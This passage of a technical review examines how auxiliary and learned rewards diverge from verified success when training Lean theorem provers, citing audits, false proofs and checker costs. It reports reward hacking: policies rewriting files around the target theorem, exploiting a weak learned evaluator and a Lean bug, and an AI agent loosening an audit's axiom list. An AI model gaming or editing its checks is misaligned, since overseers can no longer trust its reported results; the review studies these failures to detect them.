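The clearest tests come from outside theorem proving. Wang (2026, *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*) trained language-model agents on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and gave them a small bonus for predicting their next observation. With bonus weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, success rates ended at 0% or 1%, compared with 49.5% without the bonus. The agents had learned to stay in situations they could predict perfectly. When Wang kept the bonus and removed only the division by the standard deviation, success ended at 51.6%. Keeping the division but dropping groups in which every attempt failed gave 39.6%. Most of these results are from single runs, but the differences are large.

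In one of Wang's controls, the bonus was random noise that the agent couldn't influence, and success still dropped to 23.4%, though not to zero. An auxiliary reward can therefore lower the pass rate even when the policy isn't gaming it, because in groups with no success, the normalization turns even meaningless differences into full-size updates.

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found a similar collapse with a simple hand-written reward rule. A small model solved grade-school word problems, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer minus up to 0.3 for length. Among wrong answers, the shortest scored best. Accuracy fell from about 71.5% to an average of 8% over four runs after 40 steps, and answers shrank to a few tokens. When Yu excluded groups whose attempts all had the same outcome, accuracy ended at 75.4%. Penalties of 0.1 and 0.5 gave much the same pattern. A prover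 rewarded for brevity on failed attempts could drift towards one-line guesses in the same way, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Yu also found that a filter can silently fail to protect the policy. DAPO normally filters groups by correctness, but the software Yu used lets developers filter by total reward instead. Failed attempts of different lengths then have different totals, so the filter keeps the group. In two runs that differed only in this setting, final accuracy was 76.3% when filtering by correctness and 16.0% when filtering by total reward.

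A bonus on failures isn't necessarily harmful. Yu also tried a format reward, and accuracy ended at 74.5% even without a filter, though this was a single run of 40 steps. Yu argues that shortening an answer eventually removes the solution, while formatting a wrong answer leaves the ability to solve problems intact. This seems plausible, and it suggests that format rewards are less dangerous for provers than rewards for brevity. The risk also depends on how hard the problems are for the model. A larger model already solved 91% of the same problems, and at most one group in 32 contained only failures, so the length penalty had little chance to act alone. Yu recommends logging the share of groups with no success, which prover developers could easily do.

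Kim and Yun's prover avoids the cancellation because it divides the outcome part of the advantage by its standard deviation but leaves the tactic part undivided. Halving the tactic scores would therefore halve the tactic part of the advantage. Leaving that part undivided also keeps the largest penalty on a tactic at −0.1 when every attempt at a theorem fails. By comparison, a lone verified proof in a group of eight gets +2.65 on every token.

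Another option is to normalize each reward separately before adding them, as *GDPO* (2026) does, mainly to preserve distinctions that disappear when GRPO normalizes the sum. Wang tested a version in which the weight capped the bonus's contribution after normalization. This prevented the collapse, but the agents still did worse than matched agents without the bonus.

### Fixed rules and learned scores

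Gao and colleagues blamed falling gold scores mainly on answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. A fixed rule has no training data, so it can't fail this way. If Lean runs a tactic without error, that means the same at training step 1,000 as at step 1. Developers can also read the rule before training and look for easy ways to satisfy it. Both properties make divergence easier to interpret.

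It is harder to say whether a fixed rule makes divergence less likely. Yu's length penalty is about as simple as a rule can be, and the policy exploited it within 40 steps. A ceiling on the reward helps. Once every attempt is well formatted, a format bonus no longer varies within groups and drops out of the advantages. The bonus will probably rise quickly, flatten and stop influencing the policy, whereas a reward that keeps varying among failed attempts can continue to influence it.

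A learned score can be least reliable on hard problems, where a prover would rely on it most. Agrawal and colleagues used a model that scores each step of an informal maths solution, and multiplied the step scores. The product matched correctness reasonably well on a standard benchmark but much less well on harder problems, where many correct solutions got low scores. They trained a small policy on this product in place of the correctness reward. On hard problems, the product rose rapidly while the correctness reward stayed nearly flat. The policy's accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test set, was 14.2%, compared with 39.8% for a policy trained on correctness alone.

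Using the same product only for groups with no correct answer brought accuracy back to 39.6%. The full VeriGate method, which gives credit to individual steps, reached 41.6% on the same test and raised accuracy on a set of competition problems from 15.1% to 27.7%. VeriGate also normalizes its step scores within groups of failures, so those groups produce full-size updates, as they did in Yu's experiments. So learning from failures can help, but the outcome depends heavily on which failures the auxiliary reward favours.

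Learned rewards don't always diverge from true accuracy. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a language-model judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, its average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. This proxy-gold gap did not widen, so it isn't divergence.

Developers can compare candidate rewards before training on any of them. Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that prove properties of computer chips in *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*. They paired runs that eventually succeeded with runs that never did, and counted how often each progress measure ranked the successful run higher. After the agent's first edit, distance from a known proof ranked it higher in 76% of pairs, compared with 62% for the number of clock cycles for which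 the property was known to hold and 61% for the time needed to find a certain kind of counterexample. The last two measures also need an artificial upper limit, and at that limit they indicate a finished proof even when the property remains unproven. A test like this can rule out a poor reward, but it can't show how well a good one will keep tracking success once the policy trains on it.

### Putting both signals on one scale

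A mean auxiliary reward of 0.95 and a pass rate of 0.18 are in different units, so their difference means little. The methods from the reward-model experiments don't fix this well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prover's pass rate doubles from 2% to 4% while the share of well-formatted answers rises from 50% to 100%. In units of each measure's initial standard deviation, the pass rate rises by 0.14 and formatting by 1. The ratio from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* would then imply that 86% of the proxy's gain was not matched by verified success, even though the prover succeeds twice as often.

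A more useful approach is to translate the auxiliary reward into a pass rate. The method below is a new construction, and nobody appears to have tried it on a prover:

1. Sample many attempts from the initial policy, sort them into bands by auxiliary reward, and record the pass rate in each band.
2. At each later checkpoint, record what share of attempts falls into each band.
3. Multiply each share by the band's initial pass rate and add up the results. This is the pass rate that the auxiliary reward predicts.
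4. Subtract the observed pass rate. The difference is the calibrated gap.

In an invented run with three bands, the numbers might look like this:

| Auxiliary reward | Initial pass rate | Initial share | Later share | Later pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Middle | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| High | 60% | 10% | 70% | 25% |

The initial policy passes 0.5 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.1 × 60% = 16.5% of the time. With the later shares, the predicted pass rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 46.5%. The observed pass rate is 20%, so the gap is 26.5 percentage points. Verified success rose by 3.5 points, compared with the 30 predicted from the auxiliary reward. As the last column shows, the high band accounts for 24.5 of the 26.5 points, because high-scoring attempts now pass 25% of the time, down from 60%.

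The closest precedent is *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which evaluates language-model systems by fitting a cheap judge's scores to expensive true outcomes on a small sample. It then tests whether the average error is still zero for a new policy. If not, the evaluator refits the scores or declines to report a result. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) also subtracts actual from predicted success, for agents that were new to its predictor. Both methods have to ration or reuse true labels, while a proof checker supplies a new one with every attempt.

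The calibrated gap also accounts for ordinary noise. Gao and colleagues' formula for a noisy proxy gives the expected gold score at each proxy score, and the bands estimate the same quantity directly, without assuming normal distributions. If training only made the initial policy's high-scoring attempts more frequent, each band's pass rate would stay the same and the gap would remain zero. A gap appears when attempts with the same score succeed less often than they did before training.

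Some auxiliary rewards can't be used this way because they already contain the verdict. Kim and Yun's tactic scores, for example, are positive only in successful proofs. The top band would pass at 100% and the others at 0%, so the prediction would always match the observation. The bands need a score that doesn't depend on the verdict, such as a format check or a count of error-free tactics. They also need enough data. If the initial policy hardly ever reaches the high band, that band's pass rate is a guess, and the prediction will depend mostly on that guess once most attempts fall in the band.

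The main weakness is that the relation between score and success can shift for harmless reasons. Suppose half of the theorems are easy, with a 60% pass rate and 80% of answers well formatted, and half are hard, with a 0% pass rate and 20% well formatted, but formatting makes no difference to success on any given theorem. Well-formatted answers then pass 48% of the time overall, because most of them are attempts at easy theorems. If the policy learns to format everything and nothing else changes, the prediction rises to 48% while the pass rate stays at 30%. This 18-point gap appears even though the policy has only learned the format its developers wanted. Using separate bands for easy and hard theorems would remove it. Switching to harder training theorems or a slower checker can open a gap in a similar way.

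The error can also go the other way. A policy that gets better at mathematics will raise the pass rate within every band, which pushes the gap below zero. If the policy also games the auxiliary reward, the two effects can cancel, and the change might be visible only in the pass rates of the individual bands.

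## Which pass rate can serve as the gold signal?

A training log may contain several pass rates for the same attempts, because developers can test proofs more or less strictly. The simplest test is whether Lean compiles the file without an error. A file that contains a placeholder, an unsound axiom or a reworded theorem is not a verified success, but *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a file can still compile and that AI-generated proofs often have these faults.

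### From compiling to proving the right theorem

Each row of this table adds a requirement to the row above, so the pass rate cannot rise from one row to the next.

| An attempt passes if | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|
| Lean compiles the file without errors | A placeholder may stand in for part of the proof |
| The text also contains no placeholder | The proof may depend on a hidden gap or an invented axiom |
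| The proof also uses only approved axioms | The theorem may differ from the one the developers set |
| The statement and its definitions also match the original | The original may not express what its author meant |

Lean's `sorry` command lets people leave a gap in a proof to fill later. Lean warns about it but still compiles the file. Searching the text for `sorry` misses gaps where Lean inserted the placeholder itself after an error. An axiom check finds both kinds, because Lean turns every gap into an axiom and can list all the axioms a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, three standard axioms are harmless. Any other axiom in the list points to an unfinished proof, a custom assumption, or a calculation run by compiled code outside the kernel.

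Developers have to decide whether to allow such outside calculations, and they should keep the same rule for the whole run, because a ban that starts halfway through training would lower the pass rate even if the policy hadn't changed. GasStationManager (2025), a pseudonymous Lean developer, reported in the forum thread *A more robust RL pipeline?* that 11 of Kimina-Prover's published solutions to miniF2F, a standard set of competition problems, relied on outside calculations.

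An axiom check can't detect a changed theorem. _Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE_ (2026) points out that writing an extra assumption into a theorem's statement adds no new axiom. During that project, an AI agent once loosened the audit's list of allowed axioms, and an audit caught the change fourteen minutes later. Developers should therefore keep the checks where the policy cannot edit them. They also need to compare the definitions behind a theorem, not just its wording, because a new definition can turn a hard statement into a trivial one.

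The gold curve should be the audited pass rate, which counts only attempts that meet all four requirements, because it is the closest available measure of verified success. A policy can raise the other three pass rates without proving anything, so they are also proxies. The reward should use the same checks as the audited pass rate, since otherwise training would reward attempts that pass a looser test but fail the audit. *ProofEvolve* (2026) and *h1* (2026) apply much the same rule to final proofs.

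Even the audited pass rate depends on the original statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) tested two provers on 20 benchmark problems whose formal statements were unprovable. Neither prover solved any of them, but after the researchers corrected the statements, one solved three and the other solved two. Unprovable statements matter less for a training curve than for a leaderboard, because they count as failures at every checkpoint and lower the whole curve without changing its direction.

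GasStationManager suggests adding false theorems to the training set, so that any accepted "proof" of one exposes a fault in the checker. Jason Rute replied in the same thread that a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false. If no such proof is accepted, that is therefore only weak evidence that the checker is sound.

### The cost of stricter checking

The Lean reference recommends a tool called Comparator for proofs that might be deceptive, including unreviewed AI-generated ones. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, compares the theorem with a trusted copy, and can check the result with several independently written kernels. Xin and colleagues compared it with SafeVerify, another strict checker, and with their own checker, which covers all four requirements but assumes that every declaration went through the kernel in the normal way. On 1,000 requests from users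 of their service, the median time was 0.97 seconds for their checker, 10.1 for SafeVerify and 95.7 for Comparator.

The fast checker and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests that Comparator finished within ten minutes. However, they accepted only 58 of those proofs, and only an accepted proof can be a false acceptance, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the total suggests. The requests also came from ordinary use of the service, whereas training rewards a policy for finding a checker's weaknesses. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that people can deliberately construct false proofs that their checker accepts.

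A strict checker can also reject good proofs. SafeVerify rejected seven proofs that the other two checkers accepted, because of how Lean renames private lemmas. That was about an eighth of the accepted proofs, so switching checkers during a run could cause a visible drop in the pass rate.

In the forum thread, Rute proposed using a fast checker inside the training loop and a more thorough one periodically and on all final results. This seems sensible for the gold curve too. Only attempts that the fast checker accepts need the second check, so it adds little time when proofs are rare. In the earlier example of 256 attempts with about five successes, Comparator would take around eight minutes at its median speed.

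### What audits have removed

Bodla and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how much an axiom check changes the results of provers that had already finished training. They ran three open models on four benchmarks and listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled. For two of the models, they found no hidden gaps. The third, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, had many on PutnamBench, a set of 659 problems from an undergraduate competition:

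| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Removed by audit | Solved after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

All the removed proofs had compiled and passed a text search for placeholders. Bodla and Yang trace them to a known bug in older versions of Lean that could leave a goal unproved without the usual warning. With whole proofs, going from 32 to 128 attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but only one of the five passed the audit.

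The model also produced false proofs without tree search, so Bodla and Yang don't attribute them to the search. They suggest that search may just find more of them. Each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run, so the difference between the methods is uncertain. Because the models were frozen, the audit can't show whether reinforcement learning made false proofs more common.

Meituan's LongCat team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, did see false proofs spread during training. Around step 80, the pass rate on the training theorems suddenly shot up. The reward required the file to compile and the target theorem to stay the same, but the policy could edit everything around the theorem, and it had learned to make problems easier that way. The team wrote a parser that compares the structure of the whole file with the original problem, added this legality check to the reward, and resumed training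 from step 80. They then tested a policy from each version of the run on 1,024 training problems:

| Checks | Old reward, step 100 | Repaired reward, step 96 |
|---|---|---|
| File compiles, with no gaps | 97.9% | 69.8% |
| Target theorem also unchanged | 97.6% | 68.6% |
| Rest of the file also legal | 27.9% | 48.7% |

The policy that cheated scored 29 points higher than the other policy by the old reward's standard, but 21 points lower by the strictest standard. About 71% of the proofs that the old reward would have accepted failed the legality check. If this run had included an auxiliary reward that was also rising, a plot of that reward against the old pass rate would have looked healthy.

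The repair reduced the cheating but may not have ended it. Of the proofs from the repaired run that met the old standard, 29% still failed the legality check. Some of these may have been sound, because the parser looks for forbidden constructions but does not test whether the proof needed them. The table has no figures for step 80, so it does not show whether the first policy got worse at genuine proofs or just stopped improving.

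### Timeouts and software versions

Even an audited pass rate can move when the policy's skill hasn't changed. Training code often scores timeouts as failures, but Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* that more than half of the timeouts they audited were valid proofs. If the policy starts writing longer proofs, more of them will time out and the logged pass rate will fall. A bonus for brevity can raise the pass rate by bringing proofs that were already valid under the time limit.

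Logging timeouts separately gives a range for the true rate. Suppose Lean accepts 30% of attempts at one checkpoint, and 2% time out. At a later checkpoint, it accepts 28%, and 10% time out. The share of valid proofs was between 30% and 32% at first and between 28% and 38% later, so the apparent two-point drop could be a gain of up to eight points. Rechecking a sample of the timeouts with a longer limit would narrow the range.

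A longer time limit throughout training would also help, but it doesn't always produce a better policy. Kim and Yun sometimes got better provers with limits of 10 or 15 seconds than with 30. They attribute this to the pressure to write shorter proofs. Developers can train with a short limit and use a longer one for the gold curve. In a test by Xin and colleagues on 5,000 existing proofs, only five timed out at 150 seconds.

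The pass rate also depends on software versions. Bodla and Yang cite measurements by Gu and colleagues in which the same prover's pass@64 on miniF2F fell from 90% to 80% when only the version of Lean's mathematics library changed. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need the same versions of Lean and its library.

### A changing mix of theorems

Many developers use a curriculum, which gives the policy harder theorems as it improves. This can make the pass rate fall while the policy gets better at every kind of theorem, as in this invented example:

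| | Start | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts on easy theorems | 80% | 30% |
| Share of attempts on hard theorems | 20% | 70% |
| Pass rate on easy theorems | 60% | 70% |
| Pass rate on hard theorems | 10% | 15% |
| Logged pass rate | 50% | 31.5% |

The logged pass rate starts at 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% and ends at 0.3 × 70% + 0.7 × 15% = 31.5%. If skill had stayed the same, the new mix would have lowered the rate to 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. The curriculum therefore lowered the pass rate by 25 points, and better proving raised it by 6.5. A format bonus would hardly change with difficulty, so the bonus and the pass rate would appear to diverge on the plot.

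Holding the mix of theorems constant solves this problem. With half the weight on each kind of theorem, the pass rate rises from 35% to 42.5%. Developers can reweight the training log this way if they record results by theorem, or they can test every checkpoint on the same set of theorems, preferably ones the policy never trains on.

Filters change the mix too. The LongCat team's reinforcement learning set contains only problems that the model had solved in some attempts but not all. DAPO applies a similar filter to each group during training. If the log includes only the groups that remain, it can hide most of a real improvement. When each of *G* attempts succeeds independently with probability *p*, the average pass rate in the remaining groups is

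(*p* − *p*^*G*) / (1 − *p*^*G* − (1 − *p*)^*G*)

With groups of eight and a true pass rate of 2%, the filtered pass rate is 13.4%. If the true rate doubles to 4%, the filtered rate rises only to 14.4%, because most of the improvement comes from fewer groups having no success, and the filter removes those groups. The gold curve should therefore include every attempt from before the filter.

### One attempt or many

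Pass@k is the share of theorems proved at least once in *k* attempts, so pass@1 equals the pass rate if every theorem gets the same number of attempts. To estimate pass@k, developers usually make *n* attempts at each theorem, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and count the successes *c*. The standard unbiased estimator, which the LongCat team take from Chen and colleagues (2021), is the average over theorems of

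1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and it is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts, picked at random from the *n*, are all failures. With eight attempts, two successes and *k* = 4, the fraction is 15/70, so the estimate is 79%. The simpler calculation, 1 − (1 − 2/8)⁴, gives 68% and is too low on average. For *k* = 1, the estimator reduces to *c*/*n*. It assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't suit tree search, where earlier results influence later attempts.

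Pass@1 is the better metric to compare with the mean auxiliary reward, because both are averages over single attempts. Pass@k is useful for checking whether the policy can still prove a wide range of theorems. Suppose a policy proves each of ten theorems 20% of the time, and after training it always proves four of them and never proves the other six. Pass@1 doubles from 20% to 40%, but pass@8 falls from 83% to 40%, a loss that wouldn't be visible in a plot of pass@1 alone.

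Pass@k is also much more sensitive to false proofs than pass@1, because one false proof among the k attempts is enough to count a theorem as proved. If a policy has a 1% chance per attempt of getting a false proof past the checker, a theorem it cannot prove has a 1% chance of counting as proved after one attempt, 28% after 32 attempts and 72% after 128.

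## What have training runs of provers shown?

In one published training run, a prover scored higher on a proxy, a learned model that predicted Lean's verdict, while getting worse at proving theorems. No published run appears to show the same pattern for a hand-written bonus, such as a score for good format, error-free tactics or closed goals. This is limited evidence that such bonuses are safe, because the best-documented provers either earned no bonus or earned one that depended on success.

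### Tactic scores that follow the verdict

Kim and Yun came closest to a controlled comparison of the two signals. They trained copies of two 7-billion-parameter provers, STP-Lean and a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on the verdict alone, on the tactic scores alone, and on both. Each run used 10,000 training samples with four attempts per theorem and took less than a day on four GPUs.

One study plotted the two rewards, answer length, and entropy (how varied the policy's choices are) during training. With the kernel's verdict alone, success improved gradually and levelled off fairly low. With the tactic scores alone, training converged early and the tactic reward levelled off, so the policy did not drive up its tactic scores at the expense of real proofs. With both, the tactic reward kept rising and success ended higher.

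This looks reassuring, but the scoring rule left little room for anything else. Tactics score 1 in a successful proof and −0.05 or −0.1 in a failed one. If *p* is the pass rate and *f* is the average score within a failed proof, then

mean tactic reward = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

With a pass rate of 30%, the mean tactic reward is 0.23 if every failed tactic scores −0.1 and 0.265 if every one scores −0.05. A policy that padded its failed proofs with harmless steps could therefore gain at most 0.035, whereas raising the pass rate to 40% would add about 0.11. Attempts that time out score zero, so the mean could reach at most 0.30 if every failure timed out. The tactic reward therefore mostly follows the pass rate and can't rise much unless verified success does. A bonus that failed attempts can earn in full could rise much further without any increase in verified success.

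Success may also plateau for reasons unrelated to the choice of reward. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Proof Generation in Lean 4*, building proofs from lemmas can get training past a plateau, because the policy makes a wider range of attempts and its lemmas serve as new training data.

The final scores also show little sign of harm. This table gives the share of problems solved within 64 attempts on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate textbook exercises:

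| Training reward | STP-Lean, miniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek-based, miniF2F | DeepSeek-based, ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7% | 19.1% | 57.2% | 17.7% |
| Verdict only | 57.9% | 19.0% | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% | 57.8% | 17.6% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% | 57.8% | 18.5% |

Most of these differences are small. The miniF2F test has 244 problems, so the gain from 57.9% to 59.2% is about three problems. Training STP-Lean on tactic scores alone lowered its score by about two of ProofNet's 186 test problems. That drop may be chance, because the same policy scored 18.3% with 32 attempts, and doubling the attempts can't make a prover worse.

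Kim and Yun conclude that only the combination of rewards improves performance consistently. The results for STP-Lean on miniF2F support this best, but for the DeepSeek-based prover, tactic scores alone did as well as the combination on miniF2F with 64 attempts.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from credit for error-free steps. In one variant, Kim and Yun removed that credit by giving every tactic in a failed proof the same reward of −0.1. STP-Lean still solved 58.7% of miniF2F with 64 attempts. With 32 attempts it solved 57.7%, slightly more than the 57.1% it solved under the full scheme. On ProofNet it did slightly worse than under the full scheme. Some of the benefit may come from placing the reward on each tactic's first token, where the policy chooses a command. Spreading the same reward over all of a tactic's tokens lowered the miniF2F score from 59.2% to 57.8%.

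Another variant loosened the proxy by giving error-free tactics credit even after an earlier error. Scores fell to 58.2% on miniF2F and 18.3% on ProofNet. One would expect rewarding meaningless steps to lower scores, but the miniF2F drop is only two or three problems.

Entropy ended lowest in the run with both rewards, while answer length stayed stable in all three runs. Kim and Yun take the stable length as a sign that the policy had not collapsed into a few repeated patterns. This is weak evidence, since a policy can repeat one strategy in answers of any length. The benefit of extra attempts is better evidence, because a policy with little variety gains little from them. On miniF2F, the combined reward's advantage over the original STP-Lean grew from 1.2 points with 32 attempts to 2.5 with 64. On ProofNet, a 1.4-point advantage with 32 attempts disappeared with 64, so the policy may have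 lost some variety on ProofNet's textbook problems.

The published curves couldn't reveal a brief divergence, because Kim and Yun smoothed them heavily and ran the benchmarks only on each run's final checkpoint. Readers can compare the rewards with each other over time, but not with success on held-out theorems.

### Better training scores without better proofs

Ji and colleagues trained provers to use Lean's error messages. The prover writes a proof, Lean checks it, and if the proof fails, the prover receives the errors and writes a revised version. One run started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and used 1,700 theorems, chosen because the model had proved each in one-eighth to one-half of its attempts.

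Nearly every metric logged in that run improved. The total reward, the score on an internal test set, and the share of training theorems on which every attempt succeeded all rose. The policy came to call the verifier on almost every problem, which the prompt encouraged. Entropy fell slowly, and answers grew slightly longer. The total reward also includes format, but the growing share of fully solved theorems shows that the policy was proving more, at least on the training set.

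The internal test set was a small sample of the training data, so the developers could not tell from its rising score whether the policy was improving on new theorems. Scores on outside benchmarks were much flatter. ProverBench, the third benchmark, contains 325 problems from recent competitions and textbooks.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 32 | 75.6% | 76.6% |
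| miniF2F | 128 | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| ProofNet | 32 | 23.0% | 23.7% |
| ProofNet | 128 | 25.4% | 25.2% |
| ProverBench | 32 | 49.0% | 47.8% |
| ProverBench | 128 | 50.8% | 48.7% |

On ProverBench, the prover solved about four fewer problems with 32 attempts and seven fewer with 128, which is too small a drop to establish that it got worse. The safest reading is that a clear improvement in training produced little or no improvement elsewhere.

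Even the gain on miniF2F seems to come from revision. Ji and colleagues also scored the first proof in each answer, before the policy had seen any errors. With 32 attempts, these first proofs solved 75.4% of miniF2F, almost the same as the original model. Revising them raised the score to 76.6%. In a parallel run that started from a distilled Kimina prover, first proofs improved from 63.1% to 64.7%, and revision raised the score to 68.4%.

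Revision is a useful skill, but it makes the curve of kernel-verified success harder to interpret. If a policy starts calling the verifier more often, more of its attempts get a second chance, and the logged pass rate can rise even though its first proofs are no better. Developers who train provers with revision should plot success on first proofs and success after revision separately.

Lean supplied the verdicts both in training and on the benchmarks, so this run does not show an auxiliary reward diverging from verified success. The gap was between familiar theorems and new ones. Some of the proofs counted before and after training could also be invalid, because Ji and colleagues tested with Lean 4.9.0, and Bodla and Yang cite a report by the DeepSeek model's developers that the model had exploited a bug in that version.

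Ji and colleagues also describe a run that failed for a different reason. They first averaged the training loss over all tokens in a batch. When they switched to averaging it within each answer first, as GRPO does, training collapsed. They attribute the collapse to a weaker training signal from long answers. A falling pass rate can therefore come from the optimizer even when the reward is sound.

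### Bonuses for successful proofs

The appendix to the same work tests three bonuses that only successful proofs could earn. The runs started from the distilled Kimina prover, and the scores are for miniF2F with 32 attempts:

| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 63.1% |
| Verdict and format | 68.4% |
| With a bonus based on the number of tactics | 69.2% |
| With a bonus for powerful automated tactics | 68.0% |
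| With a bonus for reducing the number of goals | 67.2% |

These runs solved about two more, one fewer and three fewer problems than the run with the simple reward. Ji and colleagues saw no obvious improvement and kept the simple reward. They published final scores for these runs but no curves for the bonuses. The first bonus is also hard to interpret because its formula adds the number of tactics to the reward, which would favour longer proofs, while the text describes fewer tactics as better.

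Even a bonus that only successful proofs can earn may lead training to make some valid proofs less likely when most attempts succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of the eight attempts in a group are valid proofs with a total reward of 1.8 each, one is a valid proof with a total of 1.1, and one fails and gets 0. The average is 1.49, so the proof with 1.1 has a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely because of its style. With a bonus weight of 0.1 instead of 1, the valid proofs would get 1.08 and 1.01, the average would be 0.94, and every valid proof would have a positive advantage.

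### A learned model in place of Lean

To save time, Milikic and colleagues trained a prover against a second model that predicts whether its proofs are valid, an approach developers rarely use. With Lean alone, scoring the 1,024 attempts in each training step took about 420 seconds, or 40% of the step. They instead started Lean and the second model together. When the model finished, after about 90 seconds, the system kept the verdicts Lean had already returned and used the model's predictions for the rest. Lean supplied about 43% of the verdicts, and each step took 31% less time.

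The main evaluator is a cascade of two models. The first estimates the probability that a proof is valid. If that probability is at least 0.5, the second predicts the goals and error messages that Lean would produce. The cascade accepts a proof only if both models do. Its verdict was correct for 87.8% of 68,932 programs from three public provers.

Milikic and colleagues compared it with two weaker evaluators. One was a model with 8 billion parameters that outputs only "true" or "false", and it was 83.1% accurate at the threshold used in training. The other was ModernBERT, a much smaller and faster model, which was 58.6% accurate. All runs started from the same 8-billion-parameter prover and trained for one pass through about 21,800 theorems, or roughly 170 steps. Lean alone then judged the results on miniF2F, this time using all 488 validation and test problems:

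| Source of verdicts in training | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean, 60-second limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean, 13-second limit | 59.8% | 69.7% |
| Lean and cascade | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Lean and true/false model | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Lean and ModernBERT | 48.4% | 63.1% |
| Cascade without Lean | 59.0% | 70.7% |

With the cascade filling in for slow checks, the prover did about as well as with Lean alone. A second run with a different random seed gave similar results (62.7% and 72.1%). With ModernBERT, the prover ended up worse than it started on both measures. Every run used the same small penalties for faults such as malformed output, so the penalties don't explain the difference.

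To see how the evaluators held up, Milikic and colleagues continued the three mixed runs to step 250. At three points, they checked every attempt with Lean afterwards and measured how many invalid proofs each evaluator accepted:

| Evaluator | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 17.8% | 25.7% | 28.9% |
| True/false model | 37.0% | 56.9% | 74.1% |
| ModernBERT | 87.6% | 99.3% | 99.6% |

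This was only partly visible in accuracy on a fixed set of proofs. The true/false model scored less than five points below the cascade on that benchmark, but by step 250 it accepted invalid proofs more than twice as often.

Milikic and colleagues did not plot reward against pass rate, but their figures allow an estimate for ModernBERT. An evaluator's accuracy depends on the pass rate *p*:

accuracy = *p* × (share of valid proofs accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (share of invalid proofs rejected)

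ModernBERT accepted nearly everything, so the share of valid proofs it accepted was probably close to 1. At step 25, its accuracy was 58.2% and it rejected 12.4% of invalid proofs. Solving 0.582 = *p* + (1 − *p*) × 0.124 gives a pass rate of about 52%. The same calculation works for the later steps:

| Estimate for the ModernBERT run | Step 25 | Step 125 | Step 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that ModernBERT would accept | 94% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
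| Attempts that Lean would accept | 52% | 28% | 33% |

The proxy rose while verified success fell by around 20 points. If ModernBERT missed some valid proofs, the true pass rates were slightly higher, but that difference is much too small to explain the fall. Each estimate comes from a single training step with its own mix of theorems, so the small recovery between steps 125 and 250 may be chance.

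The policy's average reward for correctness may have stayed almost flat while the pass rate fell by more than a third. Lean supplied 37%, 29% and 33% of the verdicts at the three steps, and the evaluator's predictions supplied the rest. If the attempts that Lean checked in time were typical of the others, the average reward was about 79%, 79% and 78%. These figures are rough because Lean may finish certain kinds of proof first. Separate curves for Lean's verdicts and the evaluator's predictions would have been much more informative than their combined average.

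It is less clear how the policy exploited the evaluator. Milikic and colleagues describe the results as consistent with reward hacking, but they do not say what the false proofs looked like. The policy may have learned to write proofs that take Lean a long time to check. When an evaluator accepts almost everything, an invalid proof scores 0 if Lean checks it in time and 1 if Lean does not, so slowing Lean down could earn more reward. The share of verdicts from Lean fell at first but then partly recovered, so the figures don't establish whether this happened.

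The other two runs show that a rise in false acceptances is not always harmful. The cascade accepted more invalid proofs as training went on, but the prover trained with it still matched the one trained on Lean alone. The true/false model accepted more than half of all invalid proofs by step 125, but the prover's pass@1 after 170 steps was still almost four points above its starting value. Some of the increase in false acceptances could come from the prover improving, since its failures may then look more like real proofs and be harder for any evaluator to reject.

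Using Lean for some of the verdicts also seems to have helped. When Milikic and colleagues used the cascade for every attempt instead, pass@1 was 59.0%, about three points lower.

Pass@32 fell from 72.8% to 71.3% even when Lean supplied all the verdicts, while pass@1 rose by almost nine points. This is consistent with a policy that concentrates on proofs it can already find and tries a narrower range of proofs. A developer who sees pass@32 fall by a point or two after adding a bonus should therefore compare the result with a run without the bonus before blaming it.

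### Why there are so few examples

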